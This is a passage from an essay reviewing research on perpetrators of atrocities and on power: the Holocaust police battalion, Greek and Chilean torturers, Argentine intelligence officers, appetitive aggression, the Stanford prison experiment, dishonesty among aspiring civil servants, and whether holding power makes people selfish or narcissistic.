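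Before the battalion's first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward, and others slipped away or asked to stop after the shooting began. Browning divides the battalion into three groups. Between 10 and 20 per cent refused or avoided killing. The largest group killed when ordered to but did not seek opportunities to do so. A smaller core, whose size Browning does not estimate, became increasingly eager and volunteered for firing squads and hunts for Jews in hiding.

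Nobody had chosen these men for their cruelty, so the battalion is good evidence that a government can carry out mass murder with whoever is available. The men's testimony about their feelings is unreliable, because anyone who told a prosecutor he had enjoyed killing would have hurt his own case. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same testimony to argue that most of the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. Browning gave more weight to conformity and deference to authority, but neither of them thought the battalion had an unusual number of sadists.

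One of its company commanders, Hartwig Gnade, seems to have become cruel during the war. In 1941 he escorted Jews from Hamburg to Minsk, then took his men away on a night train so that they would not have to help shoot the Jews. In August 1942, while Jews were digging their own mass grave near Łomazy, a drunken Gnade made elderly men crawl naked in front of it and had his subordinates beat them with clubs. Browning found no sign of such behaviour from him before that day. Gnade may always have been capable of it and lacked the opportunity until then, but that does not easily explain why he kept his men out of the shooting in Minsk.

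The main evidence about camp guards is what prisoners remembered. In *The Holocaust and the Crisis of Human Behavior* (1980), George Kren and Leon Rappoport judged that no more than 10 per cent of the SS, which ran the camps, were abnormal by ordinary clinical standards. They added that survivors of most camps remembered one or a few guards as notorious for sadistic outbursts. Prisoners had far less reason than the guards themselves to make the guards look better than they were. But prisoners could see only what guards did, so a guard who quietly enjoyed the work would have looked to them like one who was just following orders.

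The SS did not always welcome open sadism. In 1943 one of its courts sentenced an officer, Max Täubner, to ten years in prison after he had murdered Jews with great cruelty and taken photographs. The judges objected to his brutality and to the photographs, which threatened discipline and secrecy, but did not object to the killing of Jews as such.

### How Greece made torturers

The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros studied military policemen who had tortured prisoners under the Greek dictatorship of 1967 to 1974. She used the testimony that 21 former soldiers gave at trials in 1975 and later interviewed 16 of them at length. None had a history of delinquency or mental disturbance before his service, and all were leading ordinary lives when she met them.

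The Greek military police chose these men from among conscripts. They wanted fit, obedient recruits from anti-communist families, and continued to watch them during training to see who could follow senseless orders and keep secrets. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, quote a military police officer as saying, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities."

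Instructors beat and insulted the recruits and made them run until they collapsed, while telling them that they belonged to an elite. The training then exposed them to torture gradually. A recruit first took food to prisoners, then guarded them, and then watched other men beat them. He then joined in group beatings, and finally his superiors ordered him to torture someone himself. Each step was only slightly worse than the last, and a man who had already beaten prisoners with his friends would have found it hard to explain why he was refusing.

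This elaborate training suggests that the officers did not expect to find enough men who would torture willingly from the start. But 16 men are a small sample, and they had good reason to blame their instructors. Haritos-Fatouros also met them years later, so she could not test whether those who became torturers had been more callous as recruits than those the officers rejected.

### Chile's convicted officers

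In *Torturers and their victims*, Marchese and Schimmenti argue that torturers who can see their victims as less than human often have a disordered personality, such as psychopathy. A study of men who served under Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator from 1973 to 1990, gives this claim some support. In *Psychopathy and crimes against humanity*, Hare, Rocuant-Salinas and colleagues (2022) assessed 101 of the 120 inmates of a prison built for people convicted of the regime's crimes. Nearly all had been soldiers or policemen, and most were serving sentences for murder or kidnapping.

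The researchers used the Psychopathy Checklist to compare them with 209 ordinary Chilean prisoners and 101 men from the community. The last four columns give the average score per item, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Group | Total (0 to 40) | Charm and manipulation | Callousness | Impulsive lifestyle | Antisocial conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinochet-era perpetrators | 21.1 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
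| Ordinary prisoners | 20.9 | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| Community men | 5.2 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The perpetrators had the same average total score as other prisoners, but they were more manipulative and callous and less impulsive. Their average score on the interpersonal and emotional items would put them above about 92 per cent of North American male prisoners. This profile is close to the one people imagine in a ruthless executive. It also fits how the men were selected. Military academies rejected applicants with a record of unlawful behaviour, and Manuel Contreras, the head of the secret police, then chose officers with a reputation for ruthlessness.

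Scores rose with rank, from an average of 19.1 for junior men to 23.7 for generals. About ten of the 20 generals in the sample, and no one of lower rank, received every available point for manipulation and callousness. Fifteen per cent of the perpetrators, all from the lower ranks, did not have the callous, manipulative profile. Hare and colleagues suggest that these men's organisation and its culture may explain their crimes better than their personalities do.

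These scores probably exaggerate how callous the men were before they committed their crimes. The assessor had read court documents about the murders and kidnappings, which would make it hard to rate a man as warm. Many of the men also called themselves political prisoners who had saved Chile from communism. Someone who believes that will express no remorse and be rated as more callous for it, however he treats his family. A second assessor closely agreed with the first on 15 of the men, but she was a senior member of the prison's staff and used the same interviews and files.

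Hare and colleagues tried to recruit men who had served the regime without being convicted, but the authorities refused permission. Without this comparison group, we can't tell whether the perpetrators were more callous than other Chilean officers of their generation. The study also did not measure sadism, so it cannot show whether the perpetrators enjoyed what they did.

### Stalled careers in Argentina

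Scharpf and Gläßel find evidence that secret policemen serve for a more mundane reason than sadism, fanaticism or coercion by the regime. They traced the careers of all 4,287 Argentine army officers who graduated from the military academy in the 1947 to 1975 cohorts. Of these, 152 served in Intelligence Battalion 601, which organised kidnappings, torture and disappearances during the dictatorship.

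Officers who had done badly at the academy were more likely to join the battalion. For an average infantry officer, the estimated chance of serving in it was 2.5 per cent if he had graduated at the top of his class and 9 per cent if at the bottom. The army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, so a weak graduate in his thirties could expect his career to end early. Officers could ask to join the battalion, and many who served there later gained access to the advanced training they needed for promotion. Better officers had little reason to take on such work. Scharpf and Gläßel cite research on Brazilian secret policemen who suffered from insomnia, high blood pressure and depression.

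Unlike most research on perpetrators, this study has a proper comparison group. It also uses grades recorded before the violence began, so officers' later reputations could not have affected them. But the grades predict service only weakly, since more than 90 per cent of officers at the bottom of their class never joined. Some of the 152 worked in logistics or counterespionage and may not have tortured anyone.

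Scharpf and Gläßel did not measure personality, so their result does not rule out a role for it either. Part of each cadet's final grade depended on his disciplinary record, and psychopathic people tend to perform worse at work. Some of the weak graduates may therefore have been both desperate for promotion and unusually callous. In a news article from the University of Copenhagen (2026), Scharpf says the same career logic applies to terrorist organisations, criminal networks and companies, and points to recruitment at the FBI and the American immigration agency ICE. His claim is plausible, but it cannot be tested with the Argentine data.

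### Soldiers who came to enjoy violence

Ambition can explain why someone takes a job as a torturer, but some people also come to enjoy violence. Psychologists at the University of Konstanz and their colleagues call this "appetitive aggression". They measure it with a 15-item questionnaire, which includes a question about whether it is exciting to make an opponent really suffer. Scores range from 0 to 60.

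For *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders* (2012), Weierstall, Huth and colleagues interviewed 51 German veterans of the Second World War, whose average age was 87. The veterans' average score for appetitive aggression, the enjoyment of violence, was 6.0, and the highest was 31. Given the spread of scores, at most three of the 51 (6 per cent) can have reached 30, the middle of the scale. Weierstall and colleagues conclude that most combatants have experienced appetitive aggression and that a lust to kill is common among soldiers. The scores give little support to this, although old men may be reluctant to tell a psychologist that they enjoyed killing.

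Scores were much higher in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Combat high or traumatic stress* (Köbach, Schaal and Elbert, 2015) reports interviews with 213 fighters who had just left armed groups there. About two-thirds said a group had forcibly recruited them at least once. Among the 95 who left during heavy fighting, 93 per cent had killed someone, and the average score was 21.9. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten would have reached 30.

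Not all of these men were sadists. The questionnaire also includes items on getting carried away once fighting starts, and a soldier may find a battle thrilling without caring whether the enemy suffers. *Appetitive Aggression in Women* reports that female combatants also find violence appealing, and that the appeal probably depends more on how much violence people have committed than on their sex.

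The best predictor of a Congolese fighter's score was how many kinds of violent act he had committed. Committing violence may create a taste for it, or people who already enjoy violence may commit more of it. Research on Ugandan child soldiers helps separate these explanations because the children had not chosen to fight but had been abducted by rebels. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* compares former child soldiers with young people who were never abducted. The former soldiers scored higher for appetitive aggression, and in both groups the only significant predictor of the score was the number of crimes a person had committed.

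This is the best evidence that the setting can make people enjoy violence, since it is hard to see how rebels could have picked out children who would later like it. It is not conclusive, because children who hated fighting may have been more likely to escape early or die.

In *Growing up in armed groups*, former child soldiers recalled that violence frightened them at first, then seemed normal, and eventually became exciting. The psychologist Roy Baumeister has explained this change with a theory that other psychologists use to explain why people come to enjoy parachute jumps, which holds that any strong emotion triggers an opposite one to restore balance. By this account, someone who tortures a prisoner for the first time feels mostly horror, with a little relief afterwards. With repetition, the horror fades and the pleasant reaction arrives sooner and grows stronger, until he looks forward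 to torturing.

People who do not come to enjoy the work may also leave it. Among the German veterans, those who scored higher on appetitive aggression had fewer trauma symptoms since the war. If the same is true of torturers, those who find the work distressing will break down or ask for a transfer, and the share of those remaining who enjoy it will rise even if nobody's feelings change.

### How large the cruel minority is

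Baumeister estimated in *Evil* (1997) that only about 5 per cent of people who do serious harm enjoy it. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid era, gave the same figure for perpetrators of all kinds, including torturers, rapists and serial killers. It added that sadism develops slowly as a result of earlier violence. Baumeister's figure is a rough judgement from many accounts of violence, and nobody has checked it against a representative sample of torturers. The share could easily be 2 per cent in one unit and 20 per cent in another.

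Whether a torturer counts as a sadist depends partly on how sadism is defined. The 1987 criteria for sadistic personality disorder did not require enjoyment, so a torturer could meet them through his work alone. Debra Kaminer and Dan Stein examined this problem in a 2001 study of South African perpetrators. *Sadistic Personality Disorder and Comorbid Mental Illness in Adolescent Psychiatric Inpatients* cites them among researchers who found that requiring pleasure in suffering for a diagnosis helps to distinguish the disorder from cruelty that arises from the situation. An assessor would also want to know whether the man was cruel before he joined the police and whether he is cruel off duty.

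### Bad settings or cruel people

The setting best explains why so many people take part. Most of Browning's policemen killed when ordered to, and the Greek torturers went back to ordinary lives. Donald Dutton and his co-authors (2005) add that there is no evidence that soldiers who rape, torture and mutilate in war had sadistic tendencies as civilians. This point is weak, since few people would have recorded such tendencies before a war, but there could not plausibly have been enough born sadists to account for the scale of the Holocaust.

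Personality is better at explaining differences between people in the same setting. The men Browning studied had the same commander and similar orders, yet some asked to be excused while others volunteered. The laboratory experiments show that people already differ in how much they enjoy hurting others, which could affect who volunteers. Some people may also seek out such settings, as research on volunteers for prison studies suggests, but conscripts and abducted children did not choose to be there.

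A small minority could do a large share of the killing. Suppose that 25 men in a battalion of 500 enjoy killing and volunteer for all 20 of its shootings, while each of the other 475 takes part in two. The 25 men, 5 per cent of the battalion, would fill about a third of the places in the firing squads, and men who had not volunteered would fill the rest.

The two explanations can also combine if enjoyment grows with practice. A recruit who is only slightly less disgusted than his comrades may volunteer more often, and each shooting may make the next one easier and more exciting. After a year he could look like a born sadist, although a psychological test on his first day would have shown little difference between him and the others.

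## Whether selfish and manipulative people seek power and win it

Selfish people could be overrepresented among leaders because they want power more than others do, are better at winning it, or keep it longer. Most research on managers, founders and politicians cannot separate these explanations, because it measures people who already hold their posts. Studies of people who do not yet have power suggest that those with dark traits want it somewhat more than others do. According to the best long-term evidence, however, selfish and combative people end up with no more power at work than anyone else.

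### Ambition for political office

Researchers usually measure political ambition by asking people whether they have thought about running for office and how qualified they feel. Peterson and Palmer (2021), in *The Dark is Rising*, asked both questions of 804 Americans who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy were more likely to have thought about running. They also felt more qualified, although the link with narcissism narrowly missed statistical significance.

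By this estimate, someone with the highest possible dark-triad score would be about 60 percentage points more likely than someone with the lowest to have thought many times about running for office. Few people are at either extreme, so typical differences are much smaller.

Some of the survey answers also look suspicious. The three dark traits, each measured with only four statements, correlated with one another at an unusually high 0.81 to 0.89, so the survey probably can't show which one matters. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism also reported more charitable activity, which is odd for people who supposedly care only about themselves. They may join charities to improve their reputations, but some respondents may have agreed with everything. That would make them seem dark, charitable and politically ambitious, and create a false link between dark traits and ambition.

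Other surveys had similar results, so careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Peterson and Palmer describe a 2017 study by Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers in which Machiavellian and narcissistic people thought themselves better qualified for a political career and more likely to succeed in one. In *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (2019), Peterson and Palmer found that Machiavellians had more political ambition and that narcissism had the most consistent link with wanting to run. The 2019 survey covered only students, according to Susquehanna University.

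These surveys measure an early form of political ambition. Thinking about running takes little effort, while a real candidate may have to spend years attending local party meetings. Narcissists who say they feel qualified may also be expressing a high opinion of themselves more than any plan to seek office.

The desire to lead may also depend on circumstances. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* reports three experiments with a total of 981 people. When people with strong dark traits felt unsure of who they were, they became more hostile to others, and this hostility increased their motivation to lead.

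### Volunteering for a prison

Some people may seek out places where cruelty is likely. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, male students played guards and prisoners in a mock jail. The researchers planned for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. Philip Zimbardo, who led the experiment, concluded that a powerful situation can make good people do evil things. But the students had answered an advertisement for a study of prison life, and people who answer such an advertisement may differ from other people.

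Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland tested this in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, which they published in 2007 as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*. They advertised in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering men $70 a day to take part in "a psychological study of prison life". A second advertisement left out the words "of prison life". They excluded anyone who reported mental health problems, a family history of them, or repeated antisocial behaviour, much as the Stanford team had. This left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other.

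The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, narcissism, Machiavellianism, authoritarianism and support for some groups dominating others. They scored lower on empathy and altruism. On scales from 1 to 5, the differences ranged from 0.25 points for empathy to 0.68 for aggression. Most of the prison volunteers' averages were near the middle of the scale, so they were not extreme.

The volunteers might have exaggerated their toughness to get into a prison study. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked 149 other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying to one of the two studies. These students' answers did not depend on which advertisement they had read, which makes exaggeration a less likely explanation.

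The advertisement probably put gentle people off as much as it attracted aggressive ones. The general study recruited its 61 volunteers within two weeks, while the prison study needed six weeks and two more newspapers to recruit 30. A job with a reputation for brutality could similarly end up with harsher applicants, even if it had no special appeal for harsh people, because kinder people would apply elsewhere.

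The experiment is weaker evidence about wanting power. Volunteers did not know whether they would be guards or prisoners, and Carnahan and McFarland think most expected to be prisoners. The prison study may therefore have attracted men who were comfortable with violence, whether or not they wanted to control anyone.

Carnahan and McFarland also discuss Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, two leaders of the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib in 2003. Both had worked as prison guards in the United States, and their company commander testified that they had asked to work in the part of Abu Ghraib where the abuse happened. He also testified that Graner had lost an earlier prison job for similar conduct. We cannot judge from two men how often this happens, but their case shows that someone can choose the setting that later seems to explain his behaviour.

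Zimbardo and his colleague Craig Haney criticised the advertisement study. McFarland and Carnahan argued in their reply, *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009), that the researchers who ran the Stanford experiment paid too little attention to who volunteers and who gets selected. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel explain the guards' behaviour differently. In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, they argue that a role seldom makes people cruel unless leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a noble cause.

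### Students who cheat and the government jobs they want

Dishonest people may want public office mainly where they expect to profit from it. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results, paying them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34 per cent reported totals that an honest person would reach only about 1 per cent of the time.

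Students who reported higher totals were more likely to prefer a government job, by 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation in the total. Students who kept more money for themselves rather than giving it to charity also preferred government jobs more often.

Cheating on the task also predicted misconduct in a real job. Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses, rewarding them with sweets because they could not pay officials in cash. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when researchers made surprise visits to their health centres.

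Denmark, which has one of the least corrupt public sectors in the world, showed the opposite pattern. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had 862 students at the University of Copenhagen guess the results of 40 dice rolls on a computer. The students reported each guess only after seeing the result, so no one could prove they had cheated. Those who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated an estimated 36 per cent of the time, and the others 46 per cent.

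Money explains part of the Danish pattern. Public jobs there pay less than private ones, and the students who cheated more cared more about pay. The gap in cheating shrank by 30 per cent once Barfort and colleagues accounted for how much students cared about pay and how much they gave to charity. They also asked students to choose between public and private jobs at various hypothetical salaries, and found that higher public pay would attract more dishonest people. Raising salaries to attract more capable officials might therefore also attract less honest ones.

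Comparing India and Denmark suggests that dishonest people go where they expect to make money and have no general preference for working for the state. But the two countries differ in many ways besides corruption, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. Barfort and colleagues cite a second Indian study with similar results and an Indonesian one that found no link between bribery in a game and wanting a public job.

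These studies also measured only dishonesty, which is one part of a dark personality. Someone who would never bully a colleague may lie about a die roll when there is no risk of getting caught. Most government jobs also carry little power. The Danish sample is more relevant here because the students were studying law, economics or political science, and about 40 per cent of Danish members of parliament have a degree in one of those subjects.

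### Disagreeable students, 14 years later

The best test of whether selfish people win power is *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, by Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020). The researchers measured people's personalities before their careers began, so the power they later gained could not have affected their scores. They also published their analysis plans in advance, which made it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

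Researchers followed two groups of graduates from American universities. The 457 people in the first group had filled in a personality questionnaire as undergraduates or business students between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, they described their influence over decisions at work, their ability to reward or punish subordinates, and their rank. The researchers combined these answers into one measure of power. The second group had 214 members, and 540 colleagues also rated these members' power and behaviour.

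Disagreeableness, which here means being quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, had almost no link with later power. People one standard deviation more disagreeable had 0.05 standard deviations more power in the first group and 0.02 more in the second, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The figures for extraversion were 0.25 and 0.24. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. Disagreeableness was no more useful to men than to women, whereas Landay and colleagues found that psychopathy was linked to becoming a leader mainly among men.

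The second group's behaviour at work suggests why disagreeable people gained no advantage in power. The table shows how closely each kind of behaviour correlated with power and with the two personality traits measured at university.

| Behaviour at work | Power | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Caring about and helping others | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
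| Building alliances and using influence | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Doing the job well | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |

Intimidating others and helping others were both associated with having more power. Disagreeable people intimidated others more but helped them less. Anderson and colleagues estimate that intimidation raised disagreeable people's power by 0.11 standard deviations, while their lack of generosity lowered it by 0.16. Extraverts did more of every behavior associated with power.

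This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. Some of the behaviour may result from having power, since a manager who can dismiss people has more opportunity both to frighten and to help them. The participants also chose which colleagues would rate them, and disagreeable people may have chosen colleagues who liked them.

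The result is only partly reassuring, because although disagreeable people gained no advantage, their employers did not keep them out of powerful positions either. The study measured how much power people ended up with, however hard they had tried to get it, so if disagreeable people were more ambitious than others, their ambition did not bring them more power.

### What the graduates can show about leaders

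The finding is closer to the pooled research on psychopathy and leadership than it first appears. Combining Anderson's two groups gives a coefficient of about 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.11. That interval rules out a large advantage for disagreeable people, but not one as small as the weak positive correlation that Landay and colleagues found for psychopathy.

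Psychopathy also differs from disagreeableness, which is close to meanness. A psychopathic person may also be bold and socially confident, and confident people did gain power in this study. Someone both callous and outgoing could therefore rise because he is outgoing. Anderson and colleagues tested whether combining the two traits gave people an extra advantage and found no significant effect in either group.

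The study included few very unpleasant people, so it mostly compared pleasant graduates with slightly less pleasant ones. If scores in the first group followed a bell curve, someone more disagreeable than about 98 per cent of its members would have scored only 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. People described themselves, however, so some may have been nastier than they admitted.

The study also included few people in top positions. The graduates were about 38 on average, and many had years of promotions ahead of them. If one graduate in a thousand eventually runs a large organisation, the two groups together would probably contain one such person or none. The researchers also excluded from the first group anyone who worked in an organisation with fewer than five employees, which removed some founders.

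The evidence that disagreeable people did no better even in cut-throat organisations is inconclusive, because the study included too few such workplaces. Participants rated how aggressive, harsh and selfish their workplace was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average in the first group was 3. A workplace one standard deviation harsher than average scored about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale. In workplaces that harsh, the coefficient for disagreeableness would be about 0.12 in the first group and 0.07 in the second, neither significantly different from the coefficient for an average workplace. Reynolds (2020), in *Selfish and combative people don't actually get ahead at work*, also suggests that disagreeable people may rise more easily in industries that do not value helpfulness.

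Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to elections, but that disagreeable politicians may struggle to keep the allies they need. Politicians also need votes, and Nai found only a weak and uncertain link between candidates' psychopathy and their vote share.

A callous candidate's success may also depend on who the followers are. *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* found in three smaller studies that people who felt unsure of who they were gave more support to leaders with psychopathic traits. This might help such leaders in a crisis, but the samples had only 58 to 189 people, and some of the leaders were hypothetical.

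### Using power and keeping it

Dark traits may affect how much people can do with power once they have it. In *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016), Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied 502 videos of speeches by the 151 senators who served between 1989 and 1998. Trained observers watched the first minute of each video for signs of virtues, such as courage and humility, and of vices, such as lack of empathy. The researchers measured influence by how many colleagues cosponsored a senator's bills, which was closely related to how many of those bills became law.

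Senators who seemed virtuous gained influence after they became committee chairs, attracting more cosponsors than before, according to *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (2016). Senators who showed signs of vice gained no influence, and those who seemed psychopathic may have lost some.

One minute of a speech is little evidence of character. Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* reports that the signs of vice included an expansive posture, a lack of emotional expression and frequent use of "I". A speaker's expression may reflect stiffness or a learned smile rather than his character. Talking about compromise was one of the signs of virtue, but a senator who has already negotiated a bill with colleagues is likely to mention compromise and to have cosponsors, whatever his character.

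Even if the observers judged the senators correctly, cosponsorship measures cooperation between near-equals. Senators cannot dismiss or arrest one another, so they have to use persuasion. Callousness may be much less of a handicap for a chief executive with a weak board, or for a ruler who controls the police.

There is little direct evidence on how long callous leaders last, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power. In related research, narcissists' popularity tends to fade, but candidates with dark traits may do better once they are in office.

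Length of tenure could greatly affect how common dark traits are among leaders, even if those traits do not help people win power. Suppose that one in ten new leaders is callous, and that callous leaders stay for ten years on average while the others stay for five. About 18 per cent of leaders in office would then be callous, nearly twice the share among new appointments. If callous leaders stayed half as long as the others, their share would be about 5 per cent.

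Companies that test candidates' personalities before appointing them could help show which is closer to the truth. Researchers would need to follow the people appointed until they left and record whether each one resigned, retired, moved to a better job or lost the post.

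## Whether holding power makes people worse

Leaders may also seem darker than other people because power changed them. Surveys of people already in charge cannot test this, so experimenters assign power at random, so that people with and without it have the same personalities on average. But this power usually lasts about an hour and is tiny compared with a prime minister's. Researchers who follow people for years can study real careers, but employers do not promote staff at random, so those who gain power may already have been different.

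### Remembering a time of power

In 2006, Adam Galinsky and his colleagues tested whether power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. They used a common method, asking 42 students to write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. The students then read about a man who recommended a restaurant to a friend. The friend had a bad meal there and emailed him to say it was marvellous. The students knew the meal was bad, but the man did not. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that he would notice the sarcasm. The difference was large, at 0.77 standard deviations.

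FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of this experiment, which it records as failed. The replication had 2,969 participants and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between the groups (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10).

In another of the 2006 experiments, people drew a capital E on their foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tested this effect again in person and online. Only their online American sample showed a difference in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which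 rules out an effect as large as the original.

Lammers and colleagues, including Galinsky, suggest that the method works only when people find it easy to remember having power, which may differ between samples. This is plausible because many students have never been in charge of anyone. But in the large replication, people who wrote longer accounts showed no stronger effect than those who wrote short ones, a rough sign that ease of recall was not the problem.

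Recalling having power may not make people feel powerful. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, neither writing about power nor seeing words related to it significantly changed how powerful people felt or how much they cared about their reputation.

### Bolder, but not clearly crueller

A much larger body of research suggests that power makes people bolder. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pooled 813 samples with 269,534 participants to test the theory that power makes people focus on rewards and act more freely, while a lack of power makes them watchful and cautious. The results supported the theory, and power affected behaviour mainly through people's emotions. In surveys of employees, however, the cause could run the other way, because employers may give more authority to people who are already cheerful and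 assertive.

In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Tyler Sabey, who led the analysis, says that power is linked to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine, which intensifies whatever a person would normally do.

In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) pooled 106 results on helping, donating and cooperating from 14,871 people whom experimenters had made to feel powerful or powerless. They found no significant overall effect. Those made to feel powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful when others could see them. When nobody could see them, they were 0.37 standard deviations less helpful, though this difference fell just short of significance.

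Zhu and colleagues' data need checking before anyone relies on the pattern. Four of the ten results for visible behaviour appear to be two experiments counted twice, because an unpublished work and a published one have the same group sizes and shares of women. The appendix also lists more than a dozen negative results with confidence intervals entirely above zero, so either the results or the intervals have the wrong sign. If the results have the wrong sign, power may make people more helpful than the analysis suggests.

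### Real power over other people's money

Experiments in which people control real money give stronger evidence that power makes people behave worse. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues assigned 162 Swiss business students to be leaders and let them decide how much they and their followers earned. Leaders could keep the default payments, share more equally, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to their followers. Some could also take 150 extra points at a cost of 180 to their followers.

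An estimated 39 per cent of leaders with one follower and three options chose to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The figure was about 60 per cent for leaders with either three followers or a fourth option, and 78 per cent for those with both.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this result. They then made 168 students leaders for 15 rounds and gave 72 of them more power as the game went on. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who chose a selfish option in all five rounds of a stage.

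| Stage | What the 72 leaders gained | Leaders who gained power | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | Two more followers | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | The option worth 150 points | 39% | 15% |

Some leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option. Of these, 81 per cent of those who gained power took it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 per cent of the others. The group that gained power was already a little more selfish in the first stage, so the effect of power is slightly smaller than this gap.

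The experiment does not show that power changed anyone's character. Most of the increase in selfish choices came in the last stage, when the selfish option became three times as profitable, and a leader who refused it for 50 points may always have been willing to take it for 150. Adding two followers also spread the same loss over three people, so each lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have seemed less cruel. To find out whether power had changed the leaders, the researchers would have to take it away and see whether the leaders stayed selfish.

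Leaders with the same amount of power also differed greatly. Even in the last stage, an estimated 22 per cent of those with the most power never chose a selfish option.

### Why only some people change

Several researchers have looked for traits that make people more likely to abuse power. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) argue in *Interpersonal Power* that power frees people to express themselves, so personality may determine whether they use it well.

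In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and became less alert to moral questions, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly and became more alert.

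Honesty did not protect leaders in the same way, although Bendahan and colleagues had expected it to. Students who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at the start of the money game, but their behaviour worsened about as much as everyone else's when they gained power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so both results could be right. The game also had only 72 leaders who gained power, so it could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

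In the same experiment, power increased selfish behaviour in leaders with low testosterone and in those with high testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as strong in the high-testosterone leaders.

*Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism* (Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, 2018) tested whether power makes people with high testosterone more narcissistic. The researchers took saliva samples from 206 people and told each of them that they had the best leadership score in their group. They then told some that they would be the "Boss" of a group task, with the right to instruct and evaluate the others and divide the money. The rest expected to share control equally. Everyone filled in a narcissism questionnaire while waiting for the task, which never took place.

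Among people with high testosterone, becoming the boss raised scores for entitlement and exploitativeness by roughly half a standard deviation. It had no effect on people with low testosterone, and it did not significantly change how superior, self-admiring or fit to lead people felt, whatever their testosterone level. The bosses with high testosterone were also more willing to agree with statements that excuse abuses of power, such as taking credit for a subordinate's ideas.

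This evidence is weak. Power's effect on entitlement did not differ significantly between the high- and low-testosterone groups (p = 0.091), although its effect on excusing abuses did. Across all participants, power raised entitlement by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance. The bosses also had no opportunity to abuse anyone, so the experiment measured only what they said they would accept.

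The two testosterone studies do not fully confirm each other either. Mead and colleagues compared each person's testosterone with that of others of the same sex, so a woman whose level was high for a woman counted as high. Bendahan and colleagues rejected that approach because men have several times as much testosterone as women. They used the actual levels and controlled for sex.

Half a standard deviation would be a substantial change if it lasted. Historians' ratings put American presidents about 0.8 standard deviations above the public on grandiose narcissism, so a change that size could account for much of the gap. But Mead and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, a few minutes after telling them they were in charge. An experiment that lasts an hour cannot show whether someone who feels entitled on the first morning in a new job will be back to normal within a month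 or become more entitled every year.

### From student days to middle age

*You're still so vain* (2020), by Eunike Wetzel and her colleagues, compared people's narcissism at 18 and at 41. Most became less narcissistic. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, some stayed at the same level and only 3 per cent became more narcissistic overall.

A study co-authored by Emily Grijalva found evidence for both selection and an effect of power. In WashU's *You're so vain, you probably think this study's about you*, Grijalva says that more narcissistic students were more likely to be supervisors 23 years later. Narcissism also fell less among those who supervised other people than among their classmates.

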